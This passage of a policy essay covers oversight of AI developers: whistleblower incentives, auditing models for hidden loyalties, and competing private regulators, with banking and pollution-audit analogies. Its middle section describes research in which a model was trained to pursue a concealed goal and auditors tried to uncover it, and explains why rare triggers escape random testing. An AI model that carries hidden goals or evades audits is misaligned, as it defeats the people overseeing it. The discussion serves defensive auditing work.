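Employees can reveal what evaluators miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of large US corporate frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. California's SB 53 protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers, which matters because a dangerous experiment may be legal. But the law's maximum fine is $1 million, so a whistleblower who received 20 percent of it would get at most $200,000, which is little compensation for risking a career and valuable stock.

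Companies can use contracts to discourage employees from blowing the whistle. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. A law can void such clauses, but tips only help if the recipient is willing to act on them, as the Wells Fargo case shows.

If only one or two people know of a hidden loyalty in a model, there may be nobody to report it, and outside auditors would have to find it in the model itself. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The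 concealed goal was fairly simple, so the experiment does not show that auditors would find one that a skilled insider had worked to hide.

Random testing is unlikely to be enough to find a hidden loyalty in a model. If the loyalty affects one request in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10 percent chance of triggering it at least once. Auditors therefore need access to the model's internals and training records. They must also confirm that the army or ministry runs exactly the version they examined, by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. If the company chose the auditor, it could pick one that looked less carefully.

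### Competing private regulators

Instead of a single regulator, Ball proposes the voluntary system mentioned earlier, in which private regulators certify developers. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and oversee the private regulators, which would compete for developers on price, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

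Ball thinks private bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and would not depend on Congress for money. He points out that Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces chip export controls even though both parties support its work. A trusted private body could also pass safety information between rival companies, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly. A similar California bill, SB 813, stalled in 2025.

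One objection to Ball's proposal is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator requires $30 million of safety work, a lenient one requires $2 million, and both provide the same legal protection. A developer would save $28 million by choosing the lenient one, and the strict one would lose its customers. Ball says his proposal has safeguards against such a race to the bottom. If the government could withdraw a lenient regulator's authority, the developer might lose legal protection worth $200 million. Choosing that regulator would then no longer save money on average once the yearly chance of withdrawal exceeded 14 percent. But the government would have to be willing to use that power, and companies would have a reason to capture whoever held it.

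Banking shows the danger of letting firms choose a regulator that depends on their fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency funded by the lenders it supervised, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, had switched to the same agency the year before it nearly collapsed. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, and found that federal supervisors downgraded the banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Two regulators can therefore judge the same firm very differently, which gives the firm a reason to choose the more lenient one.

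An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that emissions were legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. The government could likewise assign AI regulators to developers and pay the regulators from a common levy. Developers would lose the freedom to choose their regulator, which is central to Ball's plan, but private regulators could still compete for the government's approval by finding problems that others had missed.
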